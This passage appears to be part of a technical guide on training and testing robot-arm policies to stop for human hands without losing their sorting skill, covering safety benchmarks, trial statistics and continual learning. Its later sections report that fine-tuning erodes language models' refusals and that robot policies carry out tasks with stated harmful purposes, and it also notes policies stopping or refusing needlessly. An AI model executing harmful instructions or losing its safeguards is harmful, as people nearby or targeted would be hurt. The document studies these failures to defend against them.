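| Find an object | 43.0% / 13.5 | 82.2% / 12.4 | 75.0% / 4.8 | 86.5% / 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 86.0% / 10.3 | 91.2% / 7.1 | 91.8% / 7.5 | 92.8% / 0.4 |
| Find and fetch an object | 14.0% / 14.0 | 60.5% / 43.4 | 45.0% / 18.2 | 63.7% / 8.1 |

SafeVLA had the highest success and the lowest safety cost on all three tasks. Training on the task reward alone raised success nearly as much, so most of SafeVLA's gain in success over the original policy came from practising the task. But reward-only training also made the robot far more dangerous when fetching objects, so improving task performance can make a robot less safe if nobody measures the safety cost.

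SafeVLA reduced safety cost by 83.58% compared with training on the task reward alone. This headline figure is based on the sum of the costs on the three tasks, which fell from 62.8 to 10.3. Success rose by 3.85% in relative terms, or about 3 percentage points. Even after this training, the robot's average cost was about 8 per fetch attempt, which would be unacceptable if the hazard were a person's hand.

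The variety of hazards in training made a large difference. When Zhang and colleagues trained the robot to find objects in simple one-room scenes without the special hazards, its safety cost in the full test was 5.01 instead of 1.85, and its success rate was 64.5% instead of 86.5%. A ball sorter that had practised with only one dummy hand in one position might fail in the same way. Tightening the limit from 20% to 10% lowered the safety cost further, but may have slightly reduced success.

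In tasks that were almost impossible to complete, the original policy's average safety cost was 14.6. The policy trained only on the task reward averaged 71.7, often because it collided with things repeatedly, while SafeVLA averaged 2.2. SafeVLA tended to explore cautiously for a while and then mostly stop moving. This is encouraging for a robot arm whose work is blocked by a hand, although these tasks didn't include one. The researchers also moved a picking-up policy to a real two-armed robot, but they describe its obstacle avoidance without giving success or safety figures.

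### Applying the cost only where there is danger

A single penalty weight applies everywhere, even where the robot is in no danger. Tayal and Nambi (2026) argue in *ShieldVLA* that this makes policies too cautious and still leaves some violations. Their method trains a second network, called a safety critic, to predict the worst safety margin that would follow a given movement. For example, the margin could be the distance to an obstacle minus the minimum safe distance. If the margins over the next four moments are 20, 12, −3 and 8 cm, the worst is −3 cm, which reveals a violation that the average of 9.25 cm would hide.

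The critic then decides which kind of training applies:

- If the predicted worst margin is above a small threshold, the policy trains on the task reward alone.
- Otherwise it trains only to raise the margin.

For the ball sorter, this would mean training on sorting when the table is clear and on stopping when a hand is near.

In one simulated task, an arm had to reach a target past an upright cylinder. Tayal and Nambi counted an attempt as successful only if the arm reached the target without any violations. Without safety training, the success rate was 10% and the average safety cost was 45.0. SafeVLA's method gave 34% and 13.4, and theirs gave 45% and 3.5. To check that the switch itself helped, they ran a test on a wheeled robot in which they kept the critic but replaced the switch with an ordinary penalty in every situation. Safe success fell from 54% to 33%, and the safety cost rose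 from 6.9 to 7.8.

A vision-language model was used to set the margins, so nobody had to write them by hand. It graded each picture on questions such as how close the nearest obstacle was, and the researchers calibrated its grades against a record of which attempts had been unsafe. They also tried a signal that recorded only whether a collision had happened. In the cylinder task, the collision signal gave a lower cost than the graded one (1.2 instead of 3.5) but also a lower rate of safe success (25% instead of 45%). Graded costs are therefore not always safer. They seem to let the policy work closer to danger, which is useful around a cylinder but less desirable around a hand.

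All of these results come from simulation. The method needs enough practice close to danger for the critic to learn where the danger begins, and on a real robot that practice is itself dangerous, a problem that the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) also raises. *SafeDojo* (2026) avoids it by training a VLA on video generated by a world model, which predicts what the camera would show after each movement and how unsafe the result would be. The VLA can therefore practise without endangering anyone. The training can be only as good as those predictions, and a world model trained on little video of hands may predict badly what happens around them.

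### Rules that help the task and rules that interrupt it

PACT's rise in success shouldn't be expected from an arm that learns to stop for hands. PACT's safety rules also help the robot finish the task, even though PACT never rewards finishing. A gripper that pokes a bottle is likely to knock it over and fail to pick it up, and a bottle that isn't above the cup can't fill it. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that success and safety are partly correlated in their tests. SafeVLA's hazards overlap with the task too, since a robot stuck in a corner can't find what it is looking for. Among the policies trained on the task reward alone, attempts with higher safety costs failed more often.

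Stopping for a hand slows the sorting and may leave it unfinished. At best, sorting on a clear table stays at 95%, and the arm finishes the interrupted ball once the hand has gone. Neither PACT nor SafeVLA has been tested on a rule like this. Both studies also measured success mainly on the kinds of task the policy practised during safety training, so they give little evidence about skills left out of that training.

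The closest evidence on stopping comes from imitation learning. When Liu and colleagues let their trained policies take over partway through a prohibited task, the policies finished it in 1.3% of attempts, with no recorded physical incidents. They also still did well on the permitted tasks. So a policy can learn to stop in the middle of a movement, at least when the written instruction identifies the prohibited task.

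Another weakness of PACT here is that its formula counts only the cost of the next chunk of movements. If the cost is zero until a hand comes within reach, training does not favour slowing down while the hand is still approaching. The owner could make the cost rise gradually as the hand gets closer. SafeVLA and ShieldVLA take later costs into account, so they could in principle teach the arm to slow down early even if the cost applies only within reach.

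For the ball sorter, SafeVLA's approach seems the better starting point, because a program can easily check whether a ball landed in the proper bin, and rewarding that would keep the arm from drifting into safe but useless behaviour. PACT is more attractive for a task whose success is hard to measure. With either method, the owner should measure the safety cost only when a hand is near and increase its weight gradually.

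Neither method enforces anything after training, as *VLSA* (2025) also points out, so the arm still needs a separate check while it works. Chen and colleagues used such a check to make a real arm controlled by Pi0.5 stop for a hand.

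## Testing that both behaviours are present

After its safety training, the arm might sort well but ignore hands, stop for hands but drop balls, or do both only in scenes like the ones it practised. The owner has to test sorting and stopping separately, in several situations. The same tests have to be run on the original policy, because if the original arm already dropped balls from one corner of the tray, the safety training didn't cause that fault.

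### Six situations for the ball sorter

| Situation | Correct behaviour | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|
| No hand | Puts the ball in the proper bin | Lost skill if the ball lands elsewhere, needless stop if the arm halts |
| Hand present from the start | Stays still until the hand has gone | Missed stop |
| Hand arriving in mid-movement | Stops in time and keeps hold of the ball | Missed stop |
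| Hand leaving | Finishes the interrupted ball | Failure to resume if the arm stays still, lost skill if the ball lands elsewhere |
| Hand-like object, such as a pink sponge | Carries on sorting | Needless stop |
| Ball colours and positions missing from the stopping data | Sorts when the table is clear, stops when a hand is in reach | Lost skill or needless stop without a hand, missed stop with one |

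If the operator recorded stops only with red balls in the middle of the tray, the last row calls for blue balls and corners.

Each kind of failure suggests a different repair. If the arm has lost some of its sorting skill, the replay needs more sorting data. If it misses a stop, it needs more examples of stopping in that situation. If it stops needlessly, it needs more scenes in which it should keep working, including some with hand-like objects. An arm that fails to resume may have learned from recordings that ended while the hand was still there.

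In the third row, the hand should arrive in some trials while the arm reaches for a ball, and in others while it closes its gripper, carries the ball or lets go. It should sometimes arrive just after the policy has computed a new action chunk, when the arm will take longest to react. VLAs trained to avoid a prohibited task sometimes finished it when they took over partway through, so a test that starts every trial from rest could miss the most dangerous fault.

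The owner should set the pass marks before the first trial. For example, the arm must stop completely within 0.3 seconds of the hand coming into reach, and must start moving again within 5 seconds of the hand leaving. The robot's joint readings are a better record of this than a person's judgement. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025), a large study of robot policies, reports that a second group of people rechecked about 27% of its real-robot runs. The two groups disagreed on success in 2.3% of cases, which is too much error to show that stops fail less than 1% of the time.

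A safety layer can hide the policy's failure to stop by correcting its commands, so a trial should count as a pass only if the policy's uncorrected output commanded no motion.

The published test most like this plan uses simulated hands that hold objects in the arm's way. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-Safety*, trained policies on demonstrations with still and moving hands, then also tested them with unfamiliar objects in unusual grips. The arm had to go around the hand rather than stop, and any violation ended the attempt as a failure:

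| Policy | Still hand | Moving hand | Unfamiliar object and grip |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 61.3% | 50.7% | 42.7% |
| Pi0.5 | 55.3% | 58.7% | 51.3% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 50.7% | 54.7% | 50.0% |

OpenVLA-OFT was the best of the three policies when the hand was still and the worst in the other two tests, so an owner who tested only with still hands would have picked the wrong policy. In the hardest test, Pi0.5 collided in 10% of attempts and succeeded in about 51%, so nearly 40% failed without a collision. Across the benchmark, Cui and colleagues often saw arms stop out of excessive caution or swing back and forth until time ran out.

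Needless stops can appear even when nobody has trained the robot to stop. One policy that the TRI team fine-tuned to turn a cup upside down never left its starting position in 89 of 200 simulated runs. The fault disappeared when the researchers changed the test conditions, so testing only in unusual scenes would have missed it. The clear-table test is therefore as necessary as the tests with hands.

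### Why a single score misleads

Suppose the owner runs 90 trials on a clear table and 10 with a hand present, then reports one success rate. An arm that sorts 95% of balls and never stops for a hand scores about 86%. If the owner counts only safety violations, an arm that is switched off gets a perfect score.

*ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a simulated benchmark designed around this problem. It has 200 household tasks in six families, such as taking a cup from among other tableware or putting an object in a drawer. Each task also has four altered versions, which change the target's colour, the wording of the instruction, the position of the objects or the room, for a total of 1,000 scenarios. The safety rules stay the same in all five versions of a task.

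Some rules must hold throughout, such as "never drop or topple anything". The others set an order, such as "the jar stays on the table until it is closed". A program turns each rule into a small set of states and updates the current state at every step of the simulation. For the jar, the first state is "open, on the table". If the jar closes, the program moves to a state in which lifting is allowed. If the jar leaves the table first, the program moves to a violation state and stays there. The robot continues either way, so a run can end in safe success, unsafe success, safe failure or unsafe failure.

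The main measure is the share of runs that end in safe success. To avoid counting idle robots as safe, the benchmark also reports how many "engaged" runs stayed safe. A run counts as engaged once any part of the arm touches an object that matters to the task.

Before fine-tuning on the benchmark's demonstrations, three policies looked safe in 78–83% of runs but completed the task in fewer than 2%. In between half and four fifths of the safe-looking runs, the arm never touched a relevant object. Fine-tuning raised the share of runs that completed the task safely from near zero to between 7.5% and 29.8%, depending on the policy. The fine-tuned policies broke a rule in 6–21% of their successful runs.

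The effect of inaction follows from a simple product:

share of runs with a violation = share that engage × share of engaged runs with a violation

The overall violation rate is the share of runs in which the policy engaged, multiplied by the violation rate in those runs. For Pi0.5, this was 0.41 × 0.54 = 0.22 before fine-tuning and 0.84 × 0.21 = 0.18 afterwards. Its engaged runs became much safer, but it engaged about twice as often, so the overall rate changed little. For SmolVLA, a smaller policy, the overall rate rose from 17% to 37% even though its engaged runs had become safer.

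Other benchmarks show the same gap between success and safety. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) added safety checks to existing tests without changing the tasks. Fifteen policies succeeded in more than 90% of LIBERO attempts, yet 18–28% of their runs broke a safety rule. In a set of kitchen tasks, 38–56% of successful runs broke one. The scenes contain no people, and ManiGuard's rules don't cover people either, so these figures concern spills, knocks and excessive force rather than safety around human hands.

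### Adapting these measures to a stop

The ManiGuard benchmark ignores violations that happen before the arm first touches a relevant object, because it treats them as caused by the starting scene. For the ball sorter, the checks should begin with the arm's first movement, so that hitting a hand on the way to the tray counts as a violation.

The other detail is that the rule for resuming needs a deadline. A robot breaks each of ManiGuard's rules at a definite moment, but it can never be caught breaking "the arm eventually starts again", because however long the arm has waited, it might still move a second later. If the rule is "the arm starts again within 5 seconds", the robot has broken it if the arm hasn't moved by then.

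The arm should stay still when a hand is present, but a broken arm would stay still too, so stillness alone doesn't show that the arm has learned to stop. Every stopping trial should therefore end with the hand leaving and the arm finishing its task with the ball. A stop in mid-movement should count only if the arm was working properly before the hand appeared.

A missed stop can be slight or serious, and Fan and colleagues offer a way to record the difference:

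severity = min(1, amount over the limit / (severe level − limit))

If the arm may travel 2 cm after a hand arrives and the owner regards 10 cm as severe, travelling 4 cm scores 2/8 = 0.25, and travelling 10 cm or more scores 1. This score should accompany the count of missed stops. A policy that travels 4 cm in every trial has an average severity of 0.25, while one that travels 10 cm or more once in a hundred trials and stops within 2 cm in the rest averages 0.01. Either could be more dangerous, depending on how close people's hands come to the arm.

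Much of this testing can take place in a simulator, but simulation may be a poor guide to the real violation rate. Peng and colleagues compared simulated and real results for twelve combinations of policy, task and condition, with 30 simulated and 30 real runs of each. The correlation was 0.91 for success and 0.88 for safe success, but only 0.09 for the violation rate. The real scenes matched the simulated ones only approximately, and a person rather than a program judged the real violations, which may explain part of the difference. The owner can use a simulator to choose between policies and then measure the rate of missed stops on the real table.

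### Twenty stops out of twenty

Suppose the arm stops in all 20 trials with a dummy hand. If its true failure rate were 14%, the chance of 20 good stops in a row would be 0.86²⁰, or about 5%. So at the usual 95% confidence level, the test can't rule out a failure rate just under 14%. In general, after n trials without a failure,

highest plausible failure rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Trials, all successful | Highest plausible failure rate |
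|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | just under 1% |
| 2,995 | just under 0.1% |

Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer once there are more than about 30 trials. The common "plus or minus" formula for percentages doesn't work here, because it gives a margin of zero for 20 successes out of 20. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, recommends exact or Wilson intervals, which still work when a rate is close to 0 or 100%.

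At 20 seconds each, 299 trials take about 100 minutes, not counting the time to reset the table. That is a reasonable amount of testing for a robot that will work next to people. If one trial fails, the total needed to show a failure rate under 1% rises to 473.

These figures assume that the trials are independent and resemble the situations the robot will meet. *Physical AI* warns that trials with the same set-up or operator may be correlated. Three hundred trials with one dummy hand in one afternoon's light provide little evidence about gloved hands or evening light. Pooling trials from different situations can also mislead. Thirty perfect trials in each of ten situations make 300 in total, but the failure rate in any one situation could still be as high as 9.5%. The owner should run most of the trials in situations where a missed stop is most likely and would do the most harm, which probably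 means a hand arriving while the robot is moving.

Testing several saved copies of the policy and choosing one that passes increases the chance of accepting an unreliable copy. A copy that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. If the owner tests ten such copies, the chance that at least one does so is about 40%. The owner should therefore choose a copy first, then run the final test on it with fresh trials.

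### A fall from 95 to 88

Sorting needs a different calculation, because the question is whether it got worse. Suppose the arm sorted 95 of 100 balls before the safety training and 88 of 100 after it. The uncertainty in the difference is roughly

margin = 1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05/100 + 0.88 × 0.12/100) = 0.077

The drop is 7 points, give or take 7.7, so it could be due to chance. If the rates were the same over 400 trials of each policy, the margin would halve to 3.8 points and the drop would clearly be real. About 250 trials of each policy would give an 80% chance of detecting a true drop of this size. *Physical AI* uses the same method to calculate that telling a rate of 60% from one of 70% takes about 356 trials per policy.

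Published tests often use far fewer trials. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, runs 10 trials per task and notes that a result near 50% is then uncertain by about 30 points either way. It recommends at least 100 trials per task for detecting differences under 10 points. That seems optimistic, since with 100 trials per task the margin of error on the difference between two rates near 50% would still be about 14 points. Many papers don't report the number of trials. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveyed 113 papers on robots with multi-fingered hands and found that only 70 gave the number of trials behind a success rate.

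The owner can learn more from 100 trials of each policy by giving both the same 100 arrangements of balls and comparing only the arrangements where their results differ. Suppose the new policy fails in the same five arrangements as the old one and in seven more. If the training had made no difference, each of those seven would have been equally likely to favour either policy. The chance of all seven favouring the same one would be 2 × (1/2)⁷, or 1.6%, so this result is good evidence of a loss. If the 5 old failures and the 12 new ones had no arrangement in common, the chance of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 5 would be 14%, and the loss would remain uncertain.

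To match its real trials, the TRI team showed the tester the planned scene laid over the live camera picture, and the tester moved the objects until the two agreed. Each policy then attempted that scene, in random order, without the tester knowing which one was running. The random order also stops a change in the light from favouring one policy.

If a tester runs 100 trials, finds the result unclear and adds another 100, an ordinary statistical test becomes more likely to give a false alarm. Checking the results five times, after equal batches, raises that risk from 5% to about 14%. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that allows for repeated checks. The tester sets the acceptable risk and a maximum number of trials in advance. After each pair of trials, the test indicates whether one policy is better or the tester should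 continue. It needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier methods of the same kind.

The owner should also write down how each trial failed. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) recommends this. If the arm dropped the ball halfway to the bin in all seven extra failures, the stopping data may have weakened its movements in general, as in the three-weight controller. If the arm put the balls in the wrong bin, the problem is more likely in how it tells the colours apart.

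### How forgetting scores can flatter

NBT and BWT, which measure how far success on old tasks falls, have the same statistical uncertainty and some weaknesses of their own. They are differences between success rates, so a policy that starts with a low success rate can only show a small drop. NBT is 0.15 for a policy whose sorting success falls from 20% to 5%, and 0.20 for one whose success falls from 95% to 75%. The first policy gets the better score even though it lost three quarters of its original success rate and the second lost about a fifth.

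Dividing the drop by the starting success rate corrects this but exaggerates small changes when the starting rate is low. A policy that goes from two successes in 50 trials to one gets a forgetting score of 50%, though the change is well within chance. The simplest remedy is to report the success rates before and after, with the number of trials, next to any forgetting score.

Zhu and colleagues give three more reasons to distrust low forgetting on standard benchmarks. The tasks are narrow and much alike, with the same robot in similar surroundings. The benchmarks are also often part of the data on which developers pretrain VLAs, so a policy may seem to remember a task from its latest training when it already knew the task from pretraining. Finally, some studies compute the scale for the robot's movements from all the tasks before training starts, including those the robot is meant to learn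 later, which isn't possible in real use when future tasks are unknown.

Their real arms forgot far more than most simulated ones, as we would expect for these reasons, though other differences between the experiments may also have contributed. An owner can avoid the problem of familiar benchmarks by testing with the robot's own table, balls and bins. A published NBT close to zero is a reason to try a method, but it can't replace that test.

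### Checking written rules for conflicts

Trials can only sample what a robot does. When people write its behaviours as explicit rules, a program can compare every pair of rules and find some conflicts without moving the robot. Koay, Webster and colleagues (2021) built such a checker for a home robot that residents and carers can teach, as described in *Use and usability of software verification methods to detect behaviour interference*.

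Each behaviour has a list of conditions, a list of actions and a priority. When the conditions of several behaviours are all true, the robot carries out the one with the highest priority. Suppose the robot already has the behaviour "if the fridge door is open, go to the kitchen", with priority 30. Somebody then adds "if the fridge door is open and someone is on the sofa, go to the sofa and say that the door is open", with priority 10. The new behaviour will never run, because whenever its conditions are true, so are those of the first, which has a higher priority.

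The checker warns that rule A overrides rule B if all of A's conditions are also conditions of B and A has the higher priority. If the priorities are equal, it warns that A interferes with B, so B may or may not run. If A has all of B's conditions and some extra ones, the checker gives a milder warning that A might override or interfere with B. It checks the robot's whole set of behaviours in under a second.

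Twenty people tried the system, each with the checker switched on for one part of the session and off for another. On a five-point scale, they rated its help in understanding how behaviours can interfere at 4.5 with the checker and 3.8 without it, and its help in resolving inconsistent instructions at 4.0 and 3.3. Both differences were statistically significant, but ease of use hardly changed. Technical background made no significant difference, but only eight participants had programmed robots, so the study could easily have missed an effect.

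A rule-based version of the ball sorter shows what the checker can and can't find. The sorting rule is "if there is a ball in the tray, sort it", and the stopping rule is "if there is a ball in the tray and a hand in reach, hold still". If the stopping rule has lower priority, the checker correctly reports that the arm will never stop. If the stopping rule has higher priority, the checker gives the milder warning, even though the owner wants stopping to override sorting.

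If the stopping rule is shortened to "if a hand is in reach, hold still", neither rule's conditions include the other's, so the checker gives no warning, whatever the priorities. Yet a ball and a hand can be present together, and if sorting has the higher priority, the arm will keep moving. Koay and colleagues acknowledge that their method is less thorough than model checking, which examines every state a modelled system can reach. Their method also handles only conditions joined by "and", not conditions that use "or" or "not". They chose it partly because ordinary users can understand its warnings.

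A learned policy has no list of conditions to compare, so this kind of check can't show whether it has learned both to sort and to stop. The check can still help with the hand-written code around the policy, such as a routine that moves the arm aside when a bin is full. If that routine has priority over the stop, the arm could swing towards a hand even though the policy has learned to hold still.

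## Keeping the safety behaviour through later training

Suppose the ball sorter has passed its tests, and its owner then moves both bins to half their old distance from the tray and trains the arm on the new positions. Stopping for a hand is now an old skill that the new training can damage, especially if none of the new demonstrations includes a hand.

After successful safety training, the three-weight controller has the weights (1, 0, −1). It is then trained on a clear table with the nearer bins, where the target is 0.5 for a red ball and −0.5 for a blue one. This changes only w1, so training ends at (0.5, 0, −1) and the arm sorts perfectly on a clear table. But a red ball with a hand present now gives 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so the arm carries it to the blue bin instead of stopping. Before the new training, the arm stopped because w1 and w3 added up to zero.

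EWC only partly fixes this. In hand scenes all three weights are equally important, so the penalty holds w3 at −1 and pulls w1 back towards 1. With λ = 1, w1 settles at 0.75, and the arm overshoots the bins on a clear table and still moves when a hand is present. Replaying stored hand scenes leads to the weights (0.5, 0, −0.5), with which the arm reaches the bins on a clear table and stays still when a hand is present.

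### Two damaged walkers and a mug of coffee

The most direct experiments on this problem use reinforcement learning in simulation. *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods for Control* (Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas, 2025) covers two walking robots. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) adds a robot arm and more training methods.

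- The half-cheetah is a two-legged runner with a speed limit of 3.21 m/s. It loses its back or front leg and later gets it back.
- The ant has four legs and a limit of 2.62 m/s. It loses both front legs or both back legs.
- The arm closes a tap, pushes a button and closes a drawer, then does all three again. A mug of coffee stands between the arm and its goal, and the safety cost is the mug's tilt in degrees.

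The walkers' bodies change every million time steps, and the arm's task changes every two million. The safety rule stays the same throughout, so any rise in violations after a change comes from the robot's behaviour.

The researchers compared ordinary PPO, PPO with EWC, and constrained policy optimisation (CPO), a standard method of safe reinforcement learning. At each update, CPO looks for the policy with the highest expected reward that stays close to the current one and satisfies

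current average cost + predicted change in cost ≤ limit

If the limit is 25 and the current cost is 20, CPO rules out an update predicted to add 8 but allows one predicted to add 4. Both numbers come from the task the robot is practising now, and CPO has no term for earlier tasks.

Their own method, Safe EWC, adds a safety cost to PPO with EWC:

1. The robot acts, and the program records the reward and the safety cost of every step.
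2. The program replaces each reward with reward − 5 × cost.
3. PPO trains on the adjusted rewards, with an EWC penalty for each earlier task.
4. When a task ends, the program saves the weights and measures their importance on the last episodes.

The robot learns safe movements from the adjusted reward, and EWC then protects the weights that produce them. For the half-cheetah, the original reward per step is roughly its speed in metres per second, minus a small penalty for effort. The adjusted reward also subtracts 5 when the robot breaks the speed limit, so running at 5 m/s gives a reward of about 0, while running just under the limit gives about 3.2. Breaking the limit would give a higher reward only above 8.2 m/s.

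### Violations when the task changes

The table shows results from the 2026 experiments, averaged over tasks and five random seeds. Each entry gives final reward (success rate for the arm), then forgetting, then total safety cost. Forgetting is the drop between the end of one visit to a task and the start of the next visit, as a share of what the robot had gained by training.

| Method | Half-cheetah | Ant | Arm |
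|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 / 0.24 / 7,368 | 3,282 / 0.02 / 9,181 | 89% / 0.44 / 112,210 |
| PPO with EWC | 2,037 / 0.24 / 6,423 | 3,645 / 0.01 / 11,062 | 88% / 0.37 / 130,253 |
| CPO | 1,536 / 0.59 / 496 | 2,709 / 0.30 / 886 | 85% / 0.56 / 68,818 |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 / 0.18 / 393 | 2,690 / 0.05 / 312 | 14% / 0.07 / 25,014 |

Ordinary elastic weight consolidation (EWC) did little for safety because it preserves whatever the policy has learned, and a policy trained on reward alone has learned to move too fast. Constrained policy optimization (CPO) kept the walkers' safety costs low but led to the most forgetting. Safe EWC had the lowest safety cost on both walkers, with about the same reward as CPO.

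On the arm, CPO's safety cost jumped when the task first changed from the tap to the button. It jumped again when the button task returned later, although the arm had already practised pushing the button without knocking over the mug. Safe EWC's safety cost did not jump either time.

Safe EWC had a success rate of 14%, compared with 85% for CPO, so that result is not a clear win. An arm that rarely pushes the button has fewer chances to knock over a mug in front of it, and it has little skill to forget. We can't tell from this experiment how much of Safe EWC's steadiness came from remembering the rule. The arm's costs also varied widely, with standard deviations about as large as the averages.

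The half-cheetah results from the 2025 experiments give better evidence of retention. On the undamaged robot, Safe EWC began with more violations than CPO but had fewer by the fourth visit. Safe EWC lost about 20% of its reward on returning to the undamaged robot, compared with 47% for CPO, and ended with the higher reward.

Coursey and colleagues also tried two variants on the half-cheetah. In one, they treated weights that had produced unsafe movements as less important, so later training could change them more freely. Safety cost stayed at 6,294, close to that of PPO with EWC, so making those weights easier to change evidently wasn't enough to teach the policy safer movements.

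The other variant added 5 × cost to the loss and left the reward unchanged. Its results match those of PPO with EWC to the last printed digit. The researchers suggest that the penalty was too weak, but a simpler explanation is that the recorded cost entered the loss as a constant. A constant has zero gradient, so it doesn't affect training. Anyone who builds such a penalty should check that it affects the weight updates.

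The main problem for the ball sorter is that Safe EWC was tested with the mug on the table during all the arm's tasks. If no hand appears while the sorter learns its third job, every cost is zero and Safe EWC becomes ordinary EWC. The method also requires knowing when the task changes, and it discourages violations without forbidding them. The test robots received exact positions and speeds, whereas the ball sorter has to find the hand in a picture.

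### Language models that stop refusing

Language models provide a larger body of evidence, because developers routinely train them to refuse harmful requests and customers then fine-tune them for other work. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, trained the seven-billion-weight model Llama 2 on 10,000 safety examples, half of them harmful requests paired with refusals. They then fine-tuned it on harmless material and measured how often it gave an unsafe answer to a harmful request:

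| Later training | Maths problems | Film reviews | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 66.0% | 6.2% | 46.4% |
| With EWC | 44.8% | 1.6% | 8.7% |
| With replay | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.5% |

Training on maths problems damaged refusals far more than training on film review classification did, even though nothing in the maths problems contradicts a refusal. An owner therefore can't judge the danger of an update by how harmless its data look.

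DER, the replay method used here, stores harmful requests with the safe model's raw output scores and trains the new model to reproduce those scores. The store held 250 examples, equal to 5% of the maths data. In a harder test, where a tenth of the new training data was harmful, storing 50 examples worked nearly as well as storing 250, with unsafe answer rates of 3.5% and 2.3% respectively.

Replay lowered the share of maths problems solved to 22.0%, from 24.8% with plain fine-tuning. In the harder test, the model also refused 14.4% of harmless requests that looked suspicious, compared with 1.3% without replay. A robot's equivalent would be halting for a harmless object that looks dangerous, such as a pink sponge.

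Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, found that fine-tuning severely damaged the safety of Gemma 3, a model that takes images and text. Their training data were racist answers to questions about faces, so this isn't evidence about ordinary fine-tuning, but their results do show that the test format matters. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 100, the model scored 41 on written questions and 71 on questions with pictures. With a smaller LoRA, the scores were 1 and 39, so a text-only test would have passed a model that had become much less safe. A robot's safety test needs to present the hazard as the robot would meet it, through its own cameras and with its hand moving.

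### Do VLAs inherit any caution?

Many VLAs are built from language models, but the VLAs tested so far show very little of those models' caution. In *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, Karne and Balaji (2026) gave Pi0.5 ordinary kitchen tasks with harmful reasons attached, such as putting cream cheese in a bowl to make a dog sick. It completed 95–97% of them, about the same as with harmless reasons. These VLAs output only movements, so they can't refuse in words.

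Karne and Balaji also trained a simple classifier on each model's internal features to tell harmful instructions from harmless ones. They measured how often it ranked a harmful instruction above a harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score was almost perfect for the underlying language and image-and-text models. It was lower for the VLAs built on them, dropping by 0.20 for Pi0.5 and 0.27 for OpenVLA-OFT when the instruction only implied the harm. The VLAs may still hold the information in a form that a simple classifier misses. Part of the original signal may also have been vocabulary, since word counts alone were enough to score at least 0.97.

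In *HazardArena*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a real robot arm only on safe tasks, then gave it matched instructions that needed similar movements but would cause harm. The arm completed 46.0% of the safe tasks and 39.6% of the hazardous ones. When the researchers mixed in an equal number of demonstrations of backing out of hazardous tasks, it completed 47.4% of the safe tasks and 0.4% of the hazardous ones. In simulation, the remaining failures were mostly in pairs where the safe and hazardous versions looked or sounded alike, and a table with and without a half-hidden hand is such a pair.

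*Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in household scenes involving hands, babies and pets. The released VLAs did little harm because they could rarely do the tasks. Fine-tuning on hazard-free demonstrations made them more capable and more harmful. The paper also tested twelve image-and-text models that steered a robot through simple commands and could still refuse in words. When asked, ten of them recognised more than 87% of the hazardous instructions as risky, but only two of the twelve refused in more than 70% of attempts while controlling the robot.

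None of these VLAs had learned a stopping behaviour, so none of this shows a robot forgetting one. No published experiment seems to have taught a VLA to stop for people, trained it on another job and then tested whether it still stopped. The closest result on a physical robot is from Octo, which committed more violations on the air-hockey table as its fine-tuning went on.

Harmless new data can probably weaken a robot's safety behaviour even when the data doesn't involve that behaviour, as happens in language models and the three-weight controller. The percentages from the language results won't apply to robots, because a refusal is usually decided in the first few words of a reply, while a robot arm's policy has to keep the arm still in every new chunk of actions, based on an image.

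### A routine for every update

No study has tested the whole of the following routine, but each part has some support.

**The owner should reserve part of the replay for stopping.** If all tasks share the store equally, it keeps fewer stopping episodes with each task the arm learns, so the owner should set aside space for a fixed number, say 50, that no later task can take. The training program should also give stopping a fixed share of batches. With a replay frequency of 0.3 and stops in half of the replayed batches, 15% of training is on stopping. If the new job needs 4,000 steps of its own, the run takes about 5,700 steps, about 860 of them on stopping.

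That share may be too small. In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) used 15% of the training samples to teach a VLA to hold still when its instruction named no task. They trained it with three random seeds. All three policies avoided touching anything, but only one reliably kept the arm in place. The HazardArena arm did much better, and half of its training was on backing out.

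Stored examples of the robot stopping at the old bins aren't enough. The owner should also record examples of it stopping when a hand arrives during the new job, and matching examples in which the table is clear and the arm carries on.

**The safety tests should be repeated after every update**, even one that seems unrelated to hands. Retraining on unchanged data also counts, since the three policies of Jang and colleagues differed only in their random seed. The six situations in the test plan now apply to the new job as well as sorting.

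**Write the rejection rule before training.** Liu and colleagues chose among saved copies of their policies in two stages. They discarded copies that suppressed the prohibited task too weakly or had lost too much of the permitted ones, then took the copy with the highest success on the permitted tasks. They made this choice on one set of starting positions and ran the final test on another. For the ball sorter, a rule might look like this:

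| Test of the chosen copy | Reject the update if |
|---|---|
| 299 stops, most with a hand arriving in mid-movement | the arm misses any |
| 400 balls on a clear table | fewer than 92% reach the proper bin |
| 100 trials with hand-like objects | the arm halts in more than 5 |
| 100 attempts at the new job | fewer than 80 succeed |

The marks should be fixed numbers rather than comparisons with the previous version. If each update is allowed to lower sorting success by two percentage points, ten updates can take it from 95% to 75% without breaking the rule.

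A strict rule will sometimes reject a good policy. An arm that misses one stop in a thousand has a 26% chance of missing at least one in 299. Repeating the test after a missed stop, or testing a second copy, raises the chance of accepting an unreliable policy. It is better to record more stops in the situation where the miss happened, train again and test the new policy from the beginning.

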